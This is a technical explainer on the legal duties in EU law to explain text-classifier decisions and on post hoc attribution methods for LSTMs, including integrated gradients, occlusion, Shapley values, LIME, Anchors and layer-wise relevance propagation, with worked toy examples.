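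### What European law requires

Three European Union laws may require someone to explain a text classifier's prediction. They cover different decisions and impose different requirements.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can demand human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system.

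The EU Court of Justice ruled on explanations of automated decisions in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A woman had been denied a phone contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the company refused to explain it, citing trade secrets among other defences. According to *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, the ruling confirms a genuine right to an explanation of specific automated decisions. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually used to reach the result.

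The Court added that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty. Even a complete printout of an LSTM's weights and hidden states would therefore fail. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person the extent to which different data would have led to a different result.

A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs off on it. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same logic, a clerk's approval may not exempt a decision from Article 22 if the clerk nearly always follows the classifier.

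The removed post falls under the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. Under Article 17, a hosting service that removes or demotes a post must give its author a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts the service relied on and disclose any use of automated means. It must also name the law or contract term the post allegedly breaks, explain why the post breaks it, and tell the author how to appeal. It must be specific enough for the author to appeal effectively, so a bare category such as "fraud" is not enough.

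Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people can demand an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III lists the high-risk systems covered, which include those that filter job applications or classify emergency calls. It does not list spam filters or ordinary content moderation.

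### Did the 2026 omnibus postpone Article 86?

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the AI Act, but not Article 86. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and requirements for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX of the European Commission's consolidated text (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), so it still applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms the general date.

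The right may still have little effect for now. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the Annex III systems don't apply until 2 December 2027. The reworded Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already on the market by that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption extends to later copies of the same model. Public authorities must still bring their systems into line by August 2030.

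Read literally, these provisions mean that an employer who started using a CV filter in 2026 and never significantly changes it would not owe rejected applicants an explanation under Article 86. A court might read them differently, but until one does, an applicant has a firmer claim under the GDPR, at least if no person meaningfully influenced the rejection.

The two rights also overlap. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and BEUC reads this as excluding cases where the GDPR's right to an explanation applies. That leaves mainly decisions in which a person used the system's output but made up their own mind. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, Article 86 may have limited practical impact because the GDPR overshadows it.

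### Would a list of highlighted words be enough?

The Court of Justice has not ruled on whether word highlights satisfy the three duties, so this has to be judged from the wording of each duty. A list of highlighted words appears to fall short of all three, though it could form part of the explanation each one requires.

| Duty | The explanation must cover | What highlighted words leave out |
|---|---|---|
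| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | How the company used the person's data to reach the result | How the words affected the result |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | The facts, any automation, the rule, why the post breaks it, and how to appeal | The rule and the argument that the post breaks it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The system's role, and anything the decision-maker considered outside the text |

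Under the GDPR, reporting how a tested change to the text affects the decision would be a better explanation than highlighting words. A lender could write, "Without the sentence about missed payments, the system would have approved your application." The lender can verify this by running the network again without the sentence, and the applicant knows what to dispute. In the two-word test case, removing "not" from "not good" changes the score from −1 to 1, which a highlight on "not" does not show.

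The gap under the Digital Services Act is different, because a network trained on posts labelled "fraud" and "not fraud" has no access to the platform's terms of service. Even a perfectly faithful explanation could only show which words pushed the post towards the label. Someone at the platform has to connect those words to a rule, and would probably notice that the scam warning breaks none.

BEUC goes further, arguing that an explanation should let people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight or the use of biased data. Highlights on one job application can't reveal either. BEUC is a consumer lobby group, and its reading of the Act is generous, since Article 86 mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In its paper, BEUC itself calls for official guidelines to settle such questions.

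### The case for a transparent model

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by using interpretable models. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) argues that a post hoc explanation can't be fully faithful to the original model, because one that matched it in every case could replace it. If an explanation is wrong in one case in ten, people can't tell whether to trust it in any given case.

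Rudin also disputes that a model must be opaque to be accurate. Many models often fit a dataset about equally well, and a large enough set of them probably includes one that people can understand. Rudin therefore proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. A milder version of the proposal would require anyone who sells a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

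For text, the obvious alternative is logistic regression. Murdoch and colleagues trained a version on film reviews that adds up the vectors of all the words and applies one linear layer to the sum. Each word therefore adds a fixed amount to the score, so the model can't solve the two-word test case. If "not" adds 0 and "good" adds 1, "not good" must also score 1.

A regression on n-grams, which are sequences of up to n words, can distinguish "not good" from "good not". If "not" has a coefficient of 0 and "good" has 1, giving "not good" its own coefficient of −2 brings its total to 0 + 1 − 2 = −1. "Good not" still scores 1, as it should. The list of coefficients gets longer, because "not very good" needs yet another one. A review of 160 words contains up to 790 sequences of one to five words, so somebody still has to choose which reasons to show. But the coefficients of the n-grams in a review,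 plus a constant, add up exactly to the logit, so they are faithful to the model.

A transparent model would have helped with "Kolstad" too. A developer could sort the coefficients for sci.electronics and look for names near the top, without waiting for a post that happens to reveal the problem. A transparent model wouldn't help the platform name the rule that a post breaks, since its coefficients contain no more information about the terms of service than an LSTM does.

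In Murdoch and colleagues' results, the LSTM made 128 errors per thousand film reviews and the regression made 168. On Yelp, where the regression used n-grams, the LSTM made 46 errors per thousand reviews and the regression made 57. The regression therefore made 31% more errors on the film reviews and 24% more on Yelp. These differences would matter if each error were a wrongly removed post.

The regression's exact reasons might make up for some of that. Suppose that people can get mistakes corrected only when they know the reasons for a prediction, and that only the regression supplies them. On the Yelp figures, the regression would leave fewer mistakes uncorrected if people got more than 11 of its 57 errors corrected, or about a fifth. On the film reviews, they would need to get about a quarter corrected. In practice, people also win some appeals without reasons, so the required share would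 be higher. The share they would win with reasons is unknown.

### Why the accuracy gap varies

The usual reply to Rudin is that the loss in accuracy depends on the task, but it can also vary between two attempts at the same task. *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) compared an LSTM with an n-gram regression on the same Yelp dataset, and the regression had the lower error, 4.4% against 5.3%. Murdoch and colleagues followed guidelines from that paper and got the opposite result. A gap of one percentage point on Yelp is therefore weak evidence about the two kinds of model, and may only reflect how the models were trained.

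On other data, Zhang and colleagues found larger gaps in both directions. The regression had an error of 8.0% in sorting news articles into four topics, compared with 13.9% for the LSTM. The LSTM did better at classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with an error of 6.1% compared with 8.0% for the regression, after training on 3.6 million reviews.

Poerner and colleagues distinguish between small-context and large-context tasks, which helps to predict where a simple model is enough. In small-context tasks, a classifier can find and weigh short, self-contained clues. Topic and sentiment classification are mostly small-context tasks. Large-context tasks depend on links between distant words. Their example is a verb that follows "the children in the green house said that the big telescope". The verb has to be singular because its subject is the telescope. If "said that" becomes "who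 broke", the subject is the children and the verb has to be plural. An LSTM can predict the number of English verbs from the preceding words with more than 99% accuracy, whereas a list of word weights provides no good way to identify the subject.

Most decisions that call for an explanation fall somewhere in between. A fraud filter can rely on clues such as "guaranteed returns" for most posts, but it must also use the beginning of the sentence to recognise a warning. The sensible course is to train both models on the actual task and read the texts on which they disagree. The LSTM's advantage matters to the people affected if it comes mainly from posts like the scam warning, but it isn't worth having if it comes from names and email headers.

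### Have missing explanations stopped anyone?

There is little evidence that missing explanations keep text classifiers out of use. Poerner and colleagues call the difficulty of understanding neural networks a problem for real-world deployment, but they cite the blog example and the GDPR, not cases of abandoned systems. Nobody seems to have counted such cases for recurrent classifiers.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the clearest case, which comes from medicine and does not involve text. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network was the most accurate. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. But the researchers judged the neural network too risky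 to use on real patients and chose logistic regression.

Their reason was a fault much like "Kolstad". A readable set of rules trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A program that treated them as low-risk would have sent them home. The researchers could delete that rule, but they could not tell what similar patterns the neural network had learned.

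Lawsuits have also ended some uses of automated systems that people couldn't check. Houston's school district agreed in 2017 to stop dismissing teachers based on performance scores the teachers could not verify. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because outsiders could not examine how it worked. The main obstacle in both cases was secrecy, which a company or government can end by publishing what it knows, but publishing an LSTM's weights would not show people why it made a prediction.

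In content moderation, the lack of word-level explanations for individual predictions has evidently not stopped companies from deploying classifiers at enormous scale. Platforms have filed billions of statements of reasons in the European Commission's public database, many of them for fully automated decisions, and a typical entry cites a category and a contract term but no word-level evidence. The burden falls on the people who have to appeal without knowing what in their text led to the decision.

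## Scoring words by gradients and by removing them

An author whose post has disappeared wants to know which words counted, and two simple experiments can suggest an answer. One changes a word's vector slightly and measures how much the output changes. The other removes the word and runs the network again. Both need only a function that turns a text into a score, not knowledge of the network's gates or memory. Two networks that give the same output for every input therefore get the same explanation, apart from random variation in methods that use sampling. Most of these methods give each word a single number, so they have to divide joint effects, such as that of "not" and "good", between the words.

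### Scores from slopes

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes during training how the output depends on each weight, can also compute how it depends on each input number. A word with an embedding of 300 numbers has 300 such slopes, which together form its gradient. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, describe two ways to condense them into one score. For the word at position t, with $f_c$ as the logit of the target class, they are:

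$$R_t = \lVert \nabla_{x_t} f_c \rVert^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_t = (\nabla_{x_t} f_c)^{\top} x_t$$

The squared gradient norm adds up the squares of the slopes, one for each number in the word's embedding. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products. For a word with the two-number embedding (2, 1) and the slopes (0.3, −0.4), the squared norm is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and gradient times input is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Squares can't be negative, so the squared norm measures how sensitive the output is to a word but not whether the word counts for or against the class.

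In the two-word test case, n = 1 represents "not", v = 1 represents "good", and the score is v(1 − 2n). The gradient is −2v with respect to n and 1 − 2n with respect to v, so "not good" has gradients of −2 and −1. Squaring them gives 4 for "not" and 1 for "good". The squared gradient for "good" is also 1 when the word stands alone, so it doesn't show that "not" reverses the word's effect. Gradient times input does show this, because its value for "good" changes from 1 to −1. But its value for "not" is −2, so the two values add up to −3, while the classifier's score is −1.

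The excess arises because gradient times input counts the joint effect of the two words twice. In the score v − 2nv, the first term is the +1 that "good" contributes alone, and the second is a joint effect of −2 that requires both words. Each word's slope includes the whole joint effect, so "not" gets 0 − 2 = −2 and "good" gets 1 − 2 = −1. These sum to −3, while the actual score is −1, so anyone who adds up the highlighted words would think the evidence three times as strong as it is.

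### Averaging the slopes along a path

Slopes also fail where the output is flat, as in the saturated cell with six enthusiastic words. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the slopes over a whole range of inputs instead. It starts from a baseline b, a neutral input such as all-zero word vectors, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. The score of input number i is

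$$R_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 F_i\big(b + \alpha\,(x - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

where F is the output to explain, $F_i$ is its slope with respect to input number i, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. A word's score is the sum over the numbers in its embedding. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, all the scores together add up to F(x) − F(b), the change in output between the baseline and the text. This property is called completeness.

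Both n and v equal α on the path from zero to "not good", so the slopes are −2α for "not" and 1 − 2α for "good". Averaging them over α from 0 to 1 gives "not" a score of −1 and "good" a score of 0, which add up to the correct total. Each word gets half of their joint effect, and for "good" that half cancels the +1 it contributes alone. But a score of 0 can mislead an end user into thinking that "good" had no effect, although removing it would change the classifier's output from −1 to 0.

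A program approximates the integral by adding up the slopes at m evenly spaced points. In the test case, the scores add up to −(1 + 2/m). One step gives −3, the same as gradient times input, while 20 steps give −1.10 and 40 give −1.05. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the true change, but they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because it was so nonlinear. They advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is off. This check can detect numerical errors but not whether the division among the words makes sense.

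That division depends on the baseline. Integrated gradients gives "not" −2 and "good" 0 when the baseline is "good" alone, but gives "not" 0 and "good" −1 when the baseline is "not" alone. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* works through a similar example and concludes that both answers are valid because they make different comparisons. An explanation is therefore incomplete if it omits the baseline.

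For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero vectors as the baseline, though they acknowledge that no real text looks like this. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents a word with no importance. They also recommend checking that the network's output for the baseline is close to zero. If a sentiment network gives the all-zero text a logit of 0.3 and a review a logit of −1.2, the scores add up to −1.5 rather than −1.2, so they partly reflect the network's output for the all-zero text.

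The straight line is also a choice, since any other path between the same endpoints gives scores with the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that it is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness from four other sets of conditions. Their proofs strengthen the mathematical case for the method but don't settle which baseline to use.

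The method can still find important faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a convolutional network that predicts what kind of answer a question requires. The method highlighted sensible cues, such as "how many" for numeric answers, but also "charles" as evidence for a yes/no question, a shortcut much like "Kolstad".

### Removing one word at a time

Occlusion replaces one word's vector with zeros, runs the network again and records the difference:

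$$R_t = f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ with } x_t = 0)$$

Without "not", the test case scores 1, so "not" gets −1 − 1 = −2. Without "good", it scores 0, so "good" gets −1. These scores match those from gradient times input, including their sum of −3, because the toy score is linear in each word separately.

However, end users can understand an occlusion score without a definition of "contribution". A score of −2 for "not" means that the result would have been 1 without that word, which is the kind of reason a rejected applicant could use. Integrated gradients gives "not" a score of −1, which doesn't correspond to any single change that someone could try.

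Arras and colleagues define occlusion for both logits and probabilities, and the choice affects how large the scores look. If removing a word lowers the difference between two logits from 6 to 4, the probability drops only from 99.8% to 98.2%. The same decrease from 1 to −1 lowers the probability from 73% to 27%. Scores based on probabilities therefore make every word look unimportant when the network is confident. They are better for showing whether a word could have changed the decision, while logits are better for comparing words.

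Occlusion misses evidence that appears more than once. In the saturated cell with six enthusiastic words, it gives each word almost no credit, whereas integrated gradients gives each a sixth of the total. The occlusion score correctly shows an applicant how the prediction would have changed without a given word, but it is misleading about what the prediction was based on.

Omission deletes the word and closes the gap, which avoids zero vectors but moves the remaining words closer together. That matters in a network where the effect of "not" fades with distance. In the simplified model of the GRU described earlier, "good" counts about 0.4 when it comes five words after "not" and about 0.2 when it comes four words after. Deleting a neutral word between them therefore lowers the score by about 0.2, and omission assigns that difference to the neutral word, whereas occlusion keeps the distance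 and assigns it 0. Arras and colleagues use only occlusion, partly because omission did worse in an earlier test.

Poerner and colleagues also score a word by removing every run of N words that contains it, one run at a time, and averaging the changes. This can reveal evidence spread over a phrase, but it also mixes the effects of neighbouring words into each word's score. In "it was not good today", with N = 2 and the toy classifier, "not" gets −1.5 and "good" gets −1. The neutral word "was" also gets −1, because one of its two runs includes "not", so an end user would see it highlighted as strongly as "good".

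### Averaging over every order of removal

Removing one word from the full text measures its effect only when all the others are present. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, average over every possible combination of other words. If N is the set of all n words and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present, word i gets

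$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in the score from adding word i to the words in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly those words come before i when the words are added in random order. Whatever the order, each word keeps its position in the text. In the test case, adding "not" first changes nothing, and "good" then lowers the score by 1. Adding "good" first raises the score by 1, and "not" then lowers it by 2. The averages are −1 for "not" and 0 for "good", as with integrated gradients.

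Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable words get equal scores, a word that never changes anything gets 0, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, which applies the idea to machine learning. The paper groups six existing methods into one class, where each explanation is a sum of one score per feature present, and shows that Shapley's uniqueness result covers the whole class.

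The test case makes the methods look more alike than they are. The hand-built LSTM unit from the first section has the candidate tanh(v − 2n), which is −0.76 for "not good", and on this curved function all four signed scores differ:

| Method | Toy score: "not", "good" | Sum | LSTM candidate: "not", "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −2, −1 | −3 | −0.84, 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Occlusion | −2, −1 | −3 | −1.52, 0.20 | −1.32 |
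| Integrated gradients | −1, 0 | −1 | −1.52, 0.76 | −0.76 |
| Shapley values | −1, 0 | −1 | −1.24, 0.48 | −0.76 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both produce scores that add up to the correct total, but they divide it differently among the words. Sundararajan and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement on another function and call preferring either result "somewhat subjective". Requiring scores to add up to the output is useful, but many different divisions satisfy that condition.

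The formula also doesn't define what it means for a word to be absent. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, distinguish three common versions. Baseline SHAP replaces the missing word with a fixed neutral value. Interventional SHAP replaces it with values drawn at random, without regard to the words that remain. Conditional SHAP averages over inputs that contain the remaining words. If most reviews that contain "not" are negative, conditional SHAP can credit "not" with a negative effect even when the network reacts only to other words. This may be useful for studying reviews, but it explains the network's output poorly.

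Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for most texts because the number of word combinations doubles with each additional word, exceeding a million at twenty words. Marzouk and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute them in general for recurrent networks with ReLU units (which set negative values to zero), even with one fixed baseline. LSTMs use other activation functions, so the proof doesn't cover them directly, but nothing suggests that their gates make the problem easier.

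They also show that exact values, including the baseline and interventional versions, can be computed efficiently for weighted automata. Someone could therefore extract an automaton from a network and explain the automaton instead. The scores would be exact for the automaton, but only as faithful to the network as the automaton is.

In practice, programs estimate Shapley values by sampling. One approach averages the changes over random orders of the words. This estimate is right on average and becomes more precise with more orders, but each order of a 160-word review takes 160 runs of the network.

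### LIME: fitting a simple model around one text

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which runs the network on many altered copies of a text and fits a linear model to the results. The weights of that model are the word scores. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes what the standard program does.

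For a text with d distinct words, the program picks a random number s between 1 and d and removes s randomly chosen words. It does this 5,000 times and runs the classifier on each copy. It records each copy as a list z of ones and zeros that shows which words are still present, and gives it a weight π that depends only on the share of words removed:

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

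The bandwidth ν sets how quickly the weight falls, and its default is 0.25. A copy of a ten-word text gets a weight of 0.98 with one word missing, 0.50 with five missing and 0.02 with nine missing. The program then looks for the intercept β₀ and the word weights β that minimise the weighted squared error:

$$\sum_i \pi_i \Big( y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij} \Big)^2$$

Here y is the classifier's output for a copy, usually a probability. The program adds a small penalty on large weights, which has little effect with 5,000 copies and a few dozen words. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of words in the explanation to keep it readable.

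An idealised version of LIME for the test case runs the classifier on all four subsets of the two words and weights them equally. The outputs are 0 for the empty text, 0 for "not", 1 for "good" and −1 for "not good". The best linear fit has an intercept of 0.5, a weight of −1 for "not" and a weight of 0 for "good". These weights equal the Shapley values, but the fit predicts −0.5 for "not good" instead of −1, and it is also off by 0.5 on each of the other three subsets.

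Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the classifier is highly nonlinear even near the text. They suggest estimating how well the linear model fits the sampled copies and showing the result to the user. In the test case, the linear model accounts for only half of the variation in the four outputs. That figure would be a useful warning next to a heat map, which normally shows neither the fit nor the intercept.

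KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, uses the same kind of regression with different weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that these weights force the linear model to be exact for the empty text and the full text. In the test case, the intercept becomes 0 and the prediction for "not good" becomes −1, both correct. But the error has moved to the single-word texts, which the end user doesn't see. The linear model now predicts −1 for "not" alone and 0 for "good" alone, where the true scores are 0 and 1.

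LIME's results also depend on the bandwidth. Mardaoui and Garreau show an example in which the word "came" counts against the class at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and for it above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the value. An end user who has to justify a decision would get opposite reasons depending on a setting that isn't part of the classifier.

Random sampling also makes LIME's results vary between runs. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that repeated runs agree if the number of copies is large enough, but the number that guarantees this grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. Fewer copies may be enough in practice, and running LIME several times and comparing the results is a sensible way to check.

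If a classifier is linear in its word frequencies, LIME approximately recovers each word's true contribution. For small decision trees, it gives large weights to the words that decide the outcome. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them about atheism. LIME deletes words at random, which did no harm here because the classifier ignored word order.

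### What random deletion does to word order

A recurrent network's output depends on word order, but LIME's altered copies of the text disrupt that order, and its linear model can't represent it. For example, deleting "cheap but" from "not cheap but good" produces "not good", which reverses the author's judgment of quality. The network's output for "not good" then affects the scores of all four words.

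LIME also rarely keeps long phrases intact. When it removes a random number of words from a long text, a given pair of words stays intact in about a third of the copies, and a five-word phrase such as "used to be my favorite" in only about a sixth. LIME gives more weight to copies with few deletions, which helps, but most copies still give the network an incomplete phrase.

LIME also removes every occurrence of a chosen word together, a problem that *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) also describes. In "good not good", the toy classifier counts the first "good" as 1 and the second as −1, for a total of 0. Occlusion scores the two occurrences separately, as 1 and −1. LIME with equally weighted subsets gives "good" a single score of 1, which doesn't show that the word counted in both directions. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*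 (2024) analyses a variant that replaces removed words with an "unknown" symbol. This variant keeps the remaining words in their places, but still treats all occurrences of a word alike.

Poerner and colleagues developed LIMSSE to address these problems. It runs the network separately on substrings, which are unbroken runs of one to six words from the original text, instead of deleting scattered words. It draws 3,000 substrings by choosing a random length and starting point for each, then fits a linear model with one weight for each position in the text. In a 160-word review, a typical word appears in about 67 of the substrings, and about 48 contain both words of a phrase like "not good".

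The linear model can learn from three kinds of output. One version uses only the predicted class, so it works even when a company reveals only the label, but it can't distinguish weak evidence from strong. The other two fit the logit or the probability. On "not good", LIMSSE would draw the whole phrase half of the time and each single word a quarter of the time. Fitting the toy score then gives "not" −0.8 and "good" 0.2. These add up to −0.6 instead of the phrase's score of −1, because two separate weights can't represent a joint effect.

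The six-word limit also prevents LIMSSE from capturing how distant words interact. If "not" comes eight words before "good", no substring contains both, and the explanation will score "good" as positive even if the network did not. LIMSSE therefore suits tasks that depend on short clues better than tasks that depend on links between distant words.

Liu and Zhang (2022), in *REX*, add word order to the explanation. Their framework extends existing methods, including LIME, by creating altered texts through deleting words and swapping neighbouring words. It also adds features about word positions, such as "'not' comes before 'bad'". On the sentence "Bob is not a bad boy", ordinary LIME gave both "not" and "bad" high positive scores, which suggests that "Bob is a bad boy" is positive too. The extended version gave both words negative scores and gave the highest positive score to "not" coming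 before "bad".

This solves the test case, because a linear model with a weight of 0 for "not", 1 for "good" and −2 for "'not' comes before 'good'" is exact for every text in the table, including "good not". The model is also easy to explain to a user, since "good" counts in favour and "not" in front of it reverses that. Liu and Zhang limit position features to pairs of words because longer combinations are slow to sample and hard for people to follow, but a phrase such as "used to be my favorite" may need more than a pair.

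### Rules and word sets instead of scores

Scores are not the only way to report the results of such experiments. Anchors, a method by LIME's developers, looks for a rule, such as "the text contains these words", under which the prediction almost always stays the same. For a rule A and altered texts x′, the condition is

$$P\big(f(x') = f(x) \mid A(x') = 1\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where δ is the tolerated share of exceptions. For "not good", neither word is enough to keep the toy score negative, so the rule has to contain both. It therefore presents the two words as a unit and doesn't need to divide −1 between them.

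Anchors can also fail to capture word order. Liu and Zhang tested it on an LSTM that classified "He never fails in any exam" as positive and "He never attends any lecture, so he fails in any exam" as negative. Anchors explained both predictions with the same words, "never" and "fails". With Liu and Zhang's extension, the rule for the first sentence required "fails" to come directly after "never", and the rule for the second required it to come later. On the sentiment LSTM, the extended rules applied to an average of 12.3% of the altered texts, compared with 5.1% for the original rules.

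Other methods look for minimal sets of words. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, build on the sufficient input subset, a smallest set of words that leads to the same decision when all other words are missing. They object that this definition ignores evidence against the decision. They call a set of favourable words sufficient if the decision stays the same when all other favourable words are suppressed but the unfavourable ones remain. A favourable word is necessary if suppressing it changes the decision.

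Suppose a review's score is the sum of 3 for "excellent", 2 for "friendly", 2 for "fresh" and −2.5 for "slow", and any total above zero counts as positive. "Friendly" alone is sufficient under the older definition but not under the newer one, because 2 − 2.5 is negative. Under the newer definition, "excellent" alone is sufficient, and so are "friendly" and "fresh" together. No word is necessary, since the total stays positive if any one word is removed.

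Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze developed their method for convolutional networks, and it starts by scoring the features to decide which are favourable. But the basic test of removing words and checking the decision works for any classifier. It suits people who want to contest a decision, because they can see from a necessary word what would have changed the outcome, and from a sufficient set which evidence they have to rebut. But a text can have many sufficient sets, and if an explanation shows only one, someone who rebuts it may still lose the appeal because of another.

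### What each method costs

The amount of computation depends on how many times the network runs and how many words it processes each time. The table shows rough figures for a one-layer network and a review of 160 different words, counting one update per word in each forward or backward pass.

| Method | Runs of the network | Word updates |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient, gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 320 |
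| LIMSSE, 3,000 substrings | 3,000 forward, 3.5 words on average | 10,500 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 16,000 |
| Occlusion | 161 forward | 25,760 |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 5,000 forward, about 80 words on average | 400,000 |
| Shapley values, 100 random orders | 16,000 forward | 2,560,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2¹⁶⁰ forward | about 2 × 10⁵⁰ |

LIMSSE runs the network far more often than occlusion, but its substrings are so short that it needs fewer updates for texts longer than about 100 words. Occlusion can be sped up because removing a word doesn't affect the hidden states before it. Storing those states and restarting at the removed word cuts the number of updates by about half.

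Searching for a small sufficient set takes more computation. A simple search that repeatedly removes the word whose absence matters least can take up to 12,880 runs for this review and may still miss the smallest set. Anchors has to test many candidate rules on sampled texts. In Liu and Zhang's experiments with the sentiment LSTM, it took an average of 48 seconds per explanation, compared with 25 for LIME. With their extension, Anchors took 77 seconds.

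For a small LSTM, the computation required rarely rules out any method except exact Shapley values. Even LIME's 5,000 passes take less computation than one pass through the transformers that the first section compares with LSTMs. A company that explains only the decisions people appeal can run several of these methods and check whether they agree.

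## Passing the prediction back through the gates

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses a network's internal calculations to explain a prediction, whereas occlusion and LIME use only its inputs and outputs. LRP starts with the score of one class and works backward through the network's calculations to the word vectors, dividing the score at each step among the numbers that produced it. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 for image classifiers, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) lists its later extensions to recurrent networks, transformers and state-space models. LSTMs are difficult for LRP because their gates multiply signals. LRP needs a rule for dividing the credit between the gate and the signal, and that rule can determine whether "not" or "good" seems to matter.

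### Dividing a score at one layer

A neuron's relevance is the share of the class score that reaches it on the way back. The output neuron of the target class starts with its logit, and the other output neurons start with 0. Each neuron then passes back as much relevance as it received. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* compares this to an electrical junction, where the current flowing in equals the current flowing out. A word's attribution score is the total relevance that reaches the numbers in its embedding.

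Most of a network's steps are weighted sums. A neuron with the value $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ in proportion to what each input added to that sum. The usual formula is the epsilon rule:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The stabiliser ε, a small positive number, keeps the denominator away from zero. A neuron that feeds several others adds up what it receives from each of them.

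Suppose a neuron has two inputs, which contribute 1.0 and −0.6, and a bias (the constant $b_j$) of 0.1. Its value is 0.5, and it has a relevance of 1.2 to pass on.

| | Contribution | Relevance, ε = 0 | Relevance, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1.0 | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| Second input | −0.6 | −1.44 | −1.20 |
| Bias | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Stabiliser | – | 0 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

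The first input gets more than the whole 1.2 because its score must offset the second input's negative score. Scores can become extreme when contributions nearly cancel. If the second input contributed −1.09, the neuron's value would be 0.01, and without a stabiliser the first input would get 120. A stabiliser of 0.1 reduces that to about 11 but absorbs 91% of the relevance. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) chose a much smaller stabiliser, 0.001, for sentiment networks.

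The share assigned to the bias is not passed back further, because the bias has no inputs. The word scores therefore add up to the logit minus the shares assigned to biases and stabilisers. The 2017 paper also tests a version that spreads these amounts evenly over the inputs, which would give 2.2 and −1.0 in the example. The word scores then add up exactly to the logit, but they include contributions from constants that are the same in every text.

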